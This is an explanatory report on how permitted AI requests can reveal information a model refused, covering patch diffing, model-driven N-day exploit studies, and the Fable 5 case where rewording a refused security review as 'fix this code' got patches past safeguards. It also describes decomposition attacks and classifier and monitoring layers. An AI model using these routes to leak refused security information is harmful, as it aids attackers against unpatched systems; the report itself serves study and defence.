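# How permitted AI requests can reveal refused information, and whether filtering can prevent it

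## What it means for an allowed answer to reveal a refused one

Companies that offer AI models to the public decide what the models may help with, and the models refuse requests outside those limits. But a user can sometimes get the information that a refusal withheld by making a different request that the company allows.

Suppose a program consists of forty functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. One of them copies a user's text into a fixed amount of memory without first checking that it fits, so text that is too long overwrites whatever is stored next to it. A user asks a model which function is unsafe, and the model declines to say. The user then asks the model to repair the program. The model returns thirty-nine functions unchanged and one with a new line that checks the text's length. By comparing the two versions, the user learns which function lacked the check,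 even though the answer never names it, because a working repair must put the check where it was missing.

An *adjacent task* is an allowed task whose answer contains some or all of the information sought in a refused request. The practical question is whether companies can prevent this by inspecting requests and answers, and what they would lose by trying.

### Flaws, repairs and dual use

Most of the public evidence comes from computer security, which has its own terms for the parts of the example. A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and a *patch* is a change that repairs one. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Writing an exploit is a separate task from finding the flaw, because someone who knows that a function lacks a length check still has to work out how to use the resulting overflow to take control of the machine. An *N-day vulnerability*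 is a flaw that is publicly known or already patched by the maker but remains on systems whose owners have not updated, which is why a patch can still matter to an attacker after it is published.

Security work also often involves *dual use*, meaning the same knowledge or skill serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Examples from biology are clearer to an outsider. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

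Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorted requests into four categories when it described the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Prohibited uses included ransomware. High-risk dual use included developing exploits and discovering flaws that other widely available models could not find, while low-risk dual use included discovering flaws that other tools could find. The benign category included "fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities in code". These activities are connected because a model has to find an unidentified flaw before it can repair it, and finding a hard-to-find flaw is what Anthropic meant to restrict.

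### How a model comes to refuse

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the intent that a request seemed to show. For GPT-5, the company switched to scoring the answer. Automated graders give each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is the product, *r = h × s*. An answer that clearly breaks policy gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a partial answer within policy can still get a substantial one. A model trained this way tends to offer general information where its predecessor would have either refused or answered in full.

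Companies then add *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and flag those that may be harmful. OpenAI uses them alongside refusal training and warns that they can affect legitimate security work. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers run on every request to its Opus 5 models and cover files, search results and anything else the model reads. A classifier that reads answers is one kind of *output filter*, which is any mechanism that decides whether to release an answer based on its text and, often, the request.

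How much a filter reads at once affects how well it works. Anthropic's earlier systems used one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced that pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. Testers trying to extract weapons-related information found 13 serious breaks in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one. The newer design's rate is about half the older one's, but it is uncertain because it is based on only two breaks.

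When a classifier flags a request, the system can use a *fallback*, sending the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. At launch, flagged Fable 5 requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's early count, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Some of the requests that fall back are *false positives*, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through.

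A last layer reviews conversations after the model has answered, so it can catch a pattern of misuse but can't stop the answer from being given. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the model assesses each conversation after responding and passes on a priority score for human review. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

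### Judging a text and judging its effect

All of these layers work on text. Training shapes which text a model produces, and classifiers filter requests and answers. Any harm comes later and elsewhere, when a person learns something from the answer and acts on it.

If the person who asked for the missing length check to be repaired maintains the program, they install the repair and the program is safer. If they only know of a company that runs the program and is slow to update, they learn from the same text where to look for the flaw in that company's copy. Anthropic concedes that in high-risk security work, the difference between the legitimate case and the harmful one is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Neither fact can be reliably determined from the text, since a user can claim any authorization.

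Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, put the text-based view into a formula. Let *P* be the set of permissible strings, a string being any sequence of characters. A filter *f* takes a string *x* and returns it unchanged if *x* belongs to *P*; otherwise it returns some other permissible string, such as an apology. The filter looks at the string and has no information about the reader. Yet what a string conveys depends on what its reader already knows. An encrypted message is noise to most people and perfectly clear to the one who holds the key. (Mathematicians can measure how much an answer changes what a given recipient knows, which is a different quantity from how bad the answer looks.)

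Judging requests by their apparent intent can also produce inconsistent answers. Yuan and colleagues show that OpenAI's o3, a model with the older refusal training, fully answered one wording of a request and refused another that asked for exactly the same information. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test built from matched versions of the same task with different stated purposes, found that models behaved inconsistently across the versions and changed their behavior after minor paraphrases. It also found that a model can look safe on average while treating matched requests inconsistently.

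Scoring the answer instead of the request removes some of that arbitrariness, and in controlled comparisons Yuan and colleagues found that it made answers to dual-use requests safer. It also brings the rule closer to what matters, which is the answer's effects. The test in OpenAI's policy on illicit behavior is now whether a response "would materially lower the barrier to harmful action", but a model or grader still has to guess this from the text. The guess requires some idea of the *capability gain*, meaning what the answer lets an attacker do that existing tools and sources did not already allow. That gain depends on the state of the world at the time. The location of a flaw is very useful to an attacker while many systems still have it and of little use once everyone has updated, even though the answer that gives the location is the same.

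Facts from outside the conversation can help with the problem because they let companies judge the person asking, which companies can't do by inspecting the answer. Anthropic, for example, weighs what it calls account trust signals and gives some vetted organizations looser safeguards.

### Substitution, inference and combination

An allowed answer can give away refused information by three routes, which differ in how much work they leave to the user.

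In *substitution*, one allowed answer contains the refused one. For example, the length-check repair contains the location the user wanted. To find it, the user only has to compare the file before and after the repair, which ordinary software does instantly.

In *inference*, the answer falls short of the refused information and the reader works out the rest. Anthropic acknowledges that people can sometimes build an exploit after seeing a security patch, and cites this as a reason for blocking the automatic generation of exploits. The same patch can therefore be substitution for one refused question (where is the flaw?) and only raw material for another (how do I use it?). How much raw material readers need depends on their skill and, increasingly, on their tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version of the model describes a test in which the model, with its safeguards off,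 was given vulnerable builds of the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser, together with the patches for 41 flaws. In 222 of 410 runs, it produced an exploit that gave full control over what code the engine ran. General users cannot ask the protected version to do this, but the result shows that getting from a patch to an exploit does not always require a rare human expert.

Even a refusal can reveal information. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company, remarks in passing that the presence or absence of a denial is itself probably an information leak. For example, if a filter blocked only repairs of serious flaws, a user whose repair was blocked could infer that the code has a serious flaw.

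In *combination*, several allowed answers together give the user what they could not get in a single answer. When the user does this deliberately, by splitting a harmful task into individually permissible requests and combining the answers, researchers call it a *decomposition attack*. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the user has to know how the pieces fit together, though they add that the model may supply some of that knowledge. A *stateless* monitor checks each request alone, so it has only permissible pieces to check, while a *stateful* monitor checks each request together with earlier ones and has at least a chance of detecting the harmful task.

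Substitution and combination both appeared when Anthropic hired outside testers for Fable 5.1 in 2026. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It never obtained a complete working exploit from the model alone, but it reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that none involved a request its rules should have stopped. One consisted of finding and patching the flaw, which its policy permits, and in the other ten the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests that the policy also permits. Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and professional testers may not work as criminals do, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each route is outside testing.

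### Why this is different from a jailbreak, and why people disagree

An adjacent task differs from a *jailbreak*, which is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. In a jailbreak, the user typically disguises a forbidden request so that the classifiers do not recognize it, or tricks the model into breaking rules it would otherwise follow. The remedy is better detection, because the existing rules already forbid the request. An adjacent task is an undisguised request that the rules allow, so a company has to change the rules to stop it, which also stops the people who only wanted the repair.

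Inference and combination fit this distinction fairly well, but substitution is contested. The dispute became public in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found that Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but accepted the request "fix this code". That finding led the US government to impose export controls. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, calls the technique a jailbreak, noting that the model had to find the flaws in order to fix them. Anthropic calls it a minor bypass that touched only the safety margin. Moussouris, who had read the researchers' paper at Anthropic's request, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, "That is not a guardrail bypass". She also described it as "the model working as intended" in an interview with The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2026).

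The disagreement is about the rule's purpose. If the rule only forbids reviewing code for security flaws, a model can repair code without breaking it, but if the rule is meant to keep users from learning where the flaws are, the repair defeats that purpose. From September 2026, Anthropic allowed all users of Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but continued to block the search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most programs ship. An exchange that counted as a bypass in June could therefore be permitted by September, even though an attacker would learn the same things from it. Whether an exchange is called a jailbreak depends on the company's rules, so its risk has to be measured separately.

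Research on patches can show how much a reader learns from a repair. The Fable 5 case shows how a company and a government handled one such leak, and comparisons with existing tools can show whether attackers gained anything new. Mathematical proofs can show that filtering can't guarantee protection, but not how often it fails. Experiments with split tasks measure failure rates under conditions that the researchers chose. Records of deployed safeguards show what blocking catches and how it affects ordinary users, but most of this information comes from the companies.

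## What published software fixes reveal: evidence from patch research

Software fixes were revealing flaws long before anyone asked an AI model to fix code. To protect users from a flaw in a widely used program, a company has to give them a changed version, and anyone who receives it can compare it with the old one to learn what the company repaired. Security researchers call this *patch diffing*. Defenders use it to work out which of their systems have the flaw and how urgently they need to update. Attackers use it because the patch provides "a roadmap to the bug" (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, 2026).

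That roadmap stays useful for as long as machines lack the fix, a delay that Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic call the "patch gap". The gap can begin before users have anything to install, because projects that develop their software in public often post the corrected source code before they release it. For the Firefox browser fixes they studied, the median wait for a release was 19 days.

Repairs to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on everything from cloud servers to phones, go through more steps before they reach users. Developers repair the main version, then copy the repair into older, still-maintained versions, and distributors such as Ubuntu and Android copy it again into the versions that people use. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this process often takes dozens of days, and that some repairs have taken more than half a year because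 someone overlooked them. During that time, an attacker can read a repair that many users can't yet install.

Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so attackers get a fix when customers do, but customers don't all install it at once. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a fleet's devices and forces a restart only on day 11. These delays used to be tolerable because working out an attack from a patch was slow, specialized work. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, which found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

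### Exploits from patches in 2008

In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, asked whether a computer could do this specialized work by itself. Let *P* be the original program and *P′* the patched one, and let φ be a safety policy, which is a rule that labels any run of a program safe or unsafe. The task is to find an input *x* for which

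φ(*P*(*x*)) = unsafe and φ(*P′*(*x*)) = safe.

An input counts as an exploit if it breaks the old version of the software but not the new one. This definition is broad, since it includes crashes as well as takeovers of the machine.

The researchers relied on how programmers usually repair one common kind of flaw. The old program accepts some inputs it can't handle safely, and the patch adds a check that rejects them. The check's position shows where the flaw is, and its condition shows which inputs trigger it, because an input that fails the check in the new program will probably cause trouble in the old one. In the earlier example of the forty functions, the added line would therefore also reveal how long a text has to be to overflow the memory.

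Brumley and colleagues tested the idea on five Microsoft programs, using patches from Windows Update, and produced an exploit for each program. The times below include comparing the unpatched and patched versions, and are for the fastest method that worked.

| Program | What the exploit did | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Web server filter | Read files in protected folders | 28 seconds |
| Windows graphics engine | Crashed the program; took control after repeated attempts | 119 seconds |
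| PNG image reader | Crashed the program; took control after repeated attempts | 131 seconds |
| Network service for group messages | Froze the whole system | 186 seconds |
| Interface library reachable through Internet Explorer | Crashed the browser; took control after repeated attempts | 378 seconds |

For three of the five (the web server filter, the image reader and the network service), the researchers knew of no public exploit, so they had not simply rediscovered something attackers could already download.

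The researchers acknowledged several limits. Their method covered only patches that fixed a flaw by adding a check, not those that enlarged the memory area instead. No single variant of their analysis succeeded on all five programs, so they needed three. They had to confirm two of the exploits by hand. A patch with several new checks could also defeat the method if an input had to fail more than one of them at once.

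Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called the 2008 study overstated. It objected that a fully functional exploit takes many steps and that the researchers had automated one of them, in certain cases. This is partly fair, since three of the exploits at first only crashed a program. But the researchers later took control in those three cases, and reading protected files is harmful without any further step. Errata Security also pointed out that hackers had been working backward from patches by hand for years. If so, people already knew that patches contained the information, and the study's main contribution was to show how fast the work could go.

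Brumley and colleagues concluded that anyone who has received a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit". They based this on the principle that defenders should assume attackers are capable. Their results show that patches can be turned into exploits, but five programs are too few to estimate the share of all patches for which this is possible.

### Hiding, delaying and speeding up a fix

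At the time, it took about 24 hours for 80% of the internet addresses that used Windows Update to check for a new patch. An attacker who received the patch in the first minutes could therefore have an exploit ready before most people had a chance to download it. Brumley and colleagues considered several ways to remove this head start.

A software maker could hide a fix by changing so much else in the program that the important difference is hard to find. The researchers thought this would easily have defeated their own prototype. It might not defeat a better tool that compared what the two versions do and ignored how their code is arranged, and disguising the code heavily can slow the program down for all users. Hiding a fix therefore delays attackers for an unknown amount of time.

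Encrypting the patch is more effective. The software maker sends out the encrypted patch over several days, then broadcasts a short key that unlocks it everywhere at nearly the same moment. Until then, attackers can learn nothing from the patch. But everyone waits longer for protection, which isn't worth it if some attackers already know about the flaw, and machines that are offline when the key goes out stay exposed.

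The last option is to deliver the patch faster without hiding anything, for example by letting users' computers pass it to one another. This shortens the time an attacker has to use the information. The researchers weren't sure delivery could be fast enough, and this approach doesn't help machines that are offline.

These remedies suit a software maker that sends one file to all its users and wants to protect them at the same time. They are hard to adapt to a model that repairs code for a single user. That user wants to read and install the repair now, so locking it would make it useless to them. The model could hide the repair among needless changes, but that would make it hard for an honest maintainer to check. Faster delivery doesn't apply when there is only one recipient.

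### Language models and N-day vulnerabilities

Models have removed much of the need for specialist labor, which used to protect people during the patch gap. Most recent studies measure success in two stages. The first is a *proof of concept*, an input that triggers the flaw on demand, usually causing a crash. The second is a full exploit that gives the attacker something useful, such as control of the machine.

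Pu and colleagues worked on the first stage, with 100 flaws in the Linux kernel that security researchers had already shown to be exploitable. They gave a model-based system the patch and the kernel as it stood just before the repair, without internet access. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the system triggered 56 of the 100 flaws with one run per flaw. Each flaw took about 19 minutes and cost about $4 on average. Repeated runs raised the total to 64. The success rate stayed above half even for flaws reported after the model's training data ended, so memory can't explain the result. The researchers checked the successful runs by hand and counted any that involved cheating as failures. Unlike the 2008 method, the system accepted patches of any form.

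Smaller programs are even easier. *PoCEvolve* (2026) started from published fixes to JavaScript code, before any detailed analysis of the flaw was available. With GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, plain prompting succeeded in 19.5% of cases, and the best purpose-built system succeeded in 58.4%. With the newer Qwen3.7-Plus, plain prompting succeeded in 77.9%. Changing the model improved results more than the purpose-built systems did, which suggests that ordinary users will gain this ability as general models improve, unless safeguards prevent it. The full system cost between 9 and 25 cents per flaw.

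For the second stage, the best evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, who tested Anthropic's models with the safeguards turned off. For each of 18 patches to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, they gave the models the source code change, the component's name, a severity rating and builds from before and after the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a proof of concept for 2 of the patches, the later Opus 4.8 for 11, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, for 14. Mythos Preview then wrote 8 working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. An exploit counted only if it worked on the old build and failed on the new one, which showed that it used the flaw the patch had fixed.

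Windows was a harder test because the models had no source code. Mythos Preview still crashed the system through 18 of 21 recently patched flaws, and in 8 cases it gave a low-privilege user full control. Those eight cost about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of them. The generally available Opus 4.8 came close to full control several times but never achieved it.

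These results do not measure how many attacks will follow. The Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine outside the full browser, and the Windows flaws help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also note that a real campaign has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, which takes time and money. But writing the exploit was the step that depended most on scarce experts, and it can now be done in less time than almost any organization takes to install updates.

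### How quickly attackers use published flaws

The timing of real attacks varies more. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws for which the security company VulnCheck first saw evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23.43% of them on or before the day the flaw appeared in CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities, down from 28.93% in 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), about 15% of the flaws were first known to be exploited between one and 31 days after publication, about 32% later in the first year, and about 30% after more than a year.

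Mandiant's figure is quite different. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The two companies measure different things. VulnCheck reports a median counted from publication in the catalog, which Garrity notes in *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) is only a proxy for when defenders learn of a flaw. Mandiant reports a mean counted from the patch, which can fall below zero because of a few flaws that attackers used long before any patch existed.

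Attackers who exploited a flaw before it was patched didn't learn how from the patch, but the patch may still have helped others. Mandiant saw at least two groups exploit flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patches, and three more do so afterward. In VulnCheck's data, the first known exploitation of more than three-quarters of the flaws came after publication, when attackers could have used a patch as a guide. The records don't show whether they did. They might equally have worked from a written advisory or copied someone else's exploit.

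Most published flaws never appear in these records. Garrity divides the number of flaws newly seen in attacks by the number newly published over the same period, and gets 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. This differs from the share of flaws that attackers ever use, because many newly exploited flaws are old and many newly published ones may be exploited later. The ratio fell from the previous six months because publications grew by 45% while known exploitation grew by 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to Garrity's comparison figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

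By mid-2026, VulnCheck's count of early attacks had not surged to match the speed that models show in the laboratory. Narrower measures do show a rise. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Some of the apparent increase in AI-written attack code is also harmless, since VulnCheck (2026) found that the growth in published exploits during 2025 included code that was misleading or did not work. These figures can't yet show what the newest models have changed, because Mythos Preview appeared only in April 2026 and evidence of exploitation often takes months to surface.

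### When a model writes the fix

All of this evidence concerns patches that software makers wrote, tested and released, but a model's repair may be wrong. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), from the password-manager company 1Password, is the best-known study of this problem. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 on six recently disclosed flaws, including ones in Linux, Chrome and the Exim mail server. The researchers chose flaws that required changes in several places to fix completely.

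Each model wrote 540 patches for each flaw, 20 for every combination of three working environments and nine prompts. Some of the prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the remedy. The researchers discarded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to have looked up the real fix. Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly, and another 20.1% fixed it but also changed unrelated behavior, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% failed to fix the flaw, introduced a new one, or both. The share of clean fixes was 31% when the prompt gave only correct guidance and 15% when it gave wrong guidance. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

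A security blogger criticized the study in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026). The blogger is hostile to 1Password for several unrelated reasons, but the post's technical points come from the paper itself. The tested models also graded the patches, and their grades matched the authors' own review only 65.9% of the time. In the Linux case, 248 patches reproduced a known mistake, and the graders identified 24. The study also had no human comparison group, and in two of the projects the maintainers' own first fix had been faulty.

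The documented grading errors mostly made the patches look better than they were, so they give no reason to think that 53.9% is too high. However, the choice of six difficult flaws and the misleading prompts make the figure higher than it would be in ordinary use. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* also reports that the researchers did not test newer and more capable models, such as Mythos. *CVE Bench*, a smaller test, had similar results. The best of five models repaired half of 20 real flaws, and the most worrying failures were patches that passed every visible test but left the flaw in place.

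*Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) offers a human baseline, though for a different task. It found that a model working alone on issues reported to software projects introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers did. Published patches can also be wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a system that exposed six flawed patches while reproducing known vulnerabilities.

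But an attacker can learn from a patch even if it doesn't work. One of 1Password's six flaws was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, where a component evaluated users' text unsafely. A correct fix would have replaced the component, but both models often filtered out certain characters before the text reached it. Someone reading that poor repair would still learn which component is dangerous and what sort of input the patch was meant to block. A product that returns only patches, with no description of the flaw, gives its users the same information.

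1Password's tests also don't cover cases where the model has to find the flaw itself, because the researchers told the models about the flaw and asked for a repair. A request like the one Amazon's researchers made of Fable 5 leaves the finding to the model as well, so its changes may include real repairs, harmless tidying and mistakes. Someone studying those changes has to test each one to find out whether it fixes a real flaw, whereas a vendor's security update is known to fix at least one.

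How much this uncertainty protects anyone depends on how easily an attacker can test leads. Brumley and colleagues could already discard meaningless changes by running each candidate input on the old program. Xiao and colleagues automated a similar check by running every attempt on both versions. An attacker who can do the same wastes only a little computer time on a wrong lead. If the software is hard to obtain or run, an expert has to judge which leads to follow, so the model's answer is less useful to non-experts. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks lowers the score for capability gain when the user needs expertise to tell good outputs from bad ones. A high error rate therefore reduces what a model's repair reveals, but no study has yet measured by how much.

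### Why defenders publish fixes anyway

If a software maker withheld a patch to avoid revealing the flaw, it would leave all its users exposed, including to attackers who had found the flaw on their own. Such attackers are common, according to figures from VulnCheck and Mandiant. Pu and colleagues point out that patches also help defenders, who can reproduce a flaw from its patch to identify which versions are affected and decide what to repair first.

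Anthropic says the security community has long held that reports of flaws help defenders, who learn what to fix, more than they help attackers, and that the US government has taken the same view of responsible disclosure in most cases. Nobody has measured both the defenders' gain and the attackers' gain. The judgment is consistent with the low ratio of exploited to published flaws, and with Garrity's finding that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery. However, some of those flaws may have escaped attack because people installed the patches.

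Publishing a fix becomes riskier as attackers develop exploits faster, so defenders are trying to shorten the patch gap. Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. Hospitals and factories often can't keep up, because medical devices and industrial controllers may allow changes only during fixed maintenance periods. Xiao and colleagues therefore also recommend preventing flaws, for example by rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors.

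The argument for publishing fixes assumes that they reach the people who need them. A vendor's patch does, even if slowly, but a model's repair goes only to the person who asked for it. That person may have pasted in code from a popular open-source project they don't work on. The project's maintainers might then know nothing about the flaw, and everyone who runs the program would be exposed with no patch to install.

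## The Fable 5 case: a request to fix code and an export control

The best-documented case of a model refusing a security question and then giving a repair that answered it involves Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for defensive security work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore the main barrier keeping its users from those abilities.

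Anthropic, the US and UK governments and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break that barrier before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that the US government had approved the release.

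### From release to suspension

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials to share a report on how its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, but it isn't clear what they had found, if anything. Amazon's reason for running its tests is also unclear, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

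The two sides disagree about how much warning and explanation Anthropic received on Friday, June 12. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote the next day that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Both sides agree that Anthropic thought the finding was minor and kept Fable 5 running.

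At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a license to make either model available outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m., three days after the release, it had turned both models off for everyone.

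The US government had never used export controls to halt an AI model that the public was already using. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a license. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals of every country. The essay questions whether he had the authority to do so. A person who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model itself, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A lawsuit filed on June 23 made a similar argument.

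The export control was much less targeted than an output filter. It applied to every use of the models, including uses unrelated to security, and it depended on a fact about users that Anthropic couldn't learn from their requests.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington to negotiate. On June 26, the government let Mythos 5 return to a list of approved organizations but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users by name.

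On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

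Because these changes came at the same time, the lifting of the controls doesn't show that officials thought the classifier had closed the gap. They may have given as much weight to the promises, or to two weeks of closer study of the original finding.

### What Amazon's researchers did

The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request and wrote about it for Luta Security. The researchers used open-source programs with flaws listed in the public CVE catalog, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Anthropic model, for a security review of the code, and Fable 5 declined. When they changed the request to "fix this code", Fable 5 produced patches. The researchers then turned the output into scripts for testing those patches, working by hand in several steps.

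The patches alone gave away part of what Fable 5 had refused to say, while the test scripts took further human work.

Anthropic's account changed. On June 12, it wrote that it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On June 30, after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, it added that the model had also produced code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. This matters because Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 classify exploit development as high-risk dual use, separate from ordinary code repair.

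Moussouris's article doesn't mention an exploit either, but in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), she said that the test scripts "could be turned into proof of concept code in a multistage process". Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Amazon's concerns centered on the model's ability to write proofs of concept, according to people familiar with those concerns.

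The test scripts and the exploit demonstration may be more alike than their names suggest. A script that tests a patch may contain an input that breaks the old version but not the new one, which is also how Brumley and colleagues defined an exploit. An attacker could use such a script as a starting point, though it may still be far from a usable attack, since many proofs of concept only crash a program. It isn't clear from the public accounts how far Fable 5's one demonstration went or how much human guidance it took.

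The choice of code also limits what the results can show. The researchers used known and planted flaws, which is a sensible way to check a method because they already knew the right answers. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. The test therefore shows that "fix this code" got past the refusal, but it does not show whether the same request would have led Fable 5 to reveal the hard-to-find flaws in important software that Anthropic most wanted to keep from attackers.

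### An unpublished report with few readers

Amazon does not appear to have published the report. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on June 16, but according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. In June, Amazon would not confirm that it had tested the model. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

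The people known to have seen the report are its authors, administration officials, Anthropic's staff and Moussouris, who wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. We Got This Covered, relaying a Politico account, reported that a senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. That would support the claim that the technique worked, but it wouldn't settle the two sides' disagreement about how dangerous it was.

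Moussouris is well qualified to judge the report. She helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the control. She told The Atlantic, in *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and she had long opposed broad export controls on security tools. She had spent years renegotiating an international agreement whose wording accidentally covered defensive work. Kahn notes that an unnamed official dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she described the report accurately.

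Other security experts supported Moussouris's conclusion, though she acknowledged that they hadn't yet read the report. More than 80 executives and researchers signed an open letter on June 14 asking Lutnick to lift the controls, and the number later grew to nearly 150. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organized the letter, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute. The letter shows that many professionals thought the controls would harm defense, but it doesn't independently confirm what Fable 5 did.

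The Fable 5 case proves that a permitted request can reveal refused information. Testers had attacked the model for thousands of hours, yet an ordinary request still produced information that it had just refused to give. Anthropic and Moussouris disagree with the government about how serious the leak was, but the basic facts aren't in dispute.

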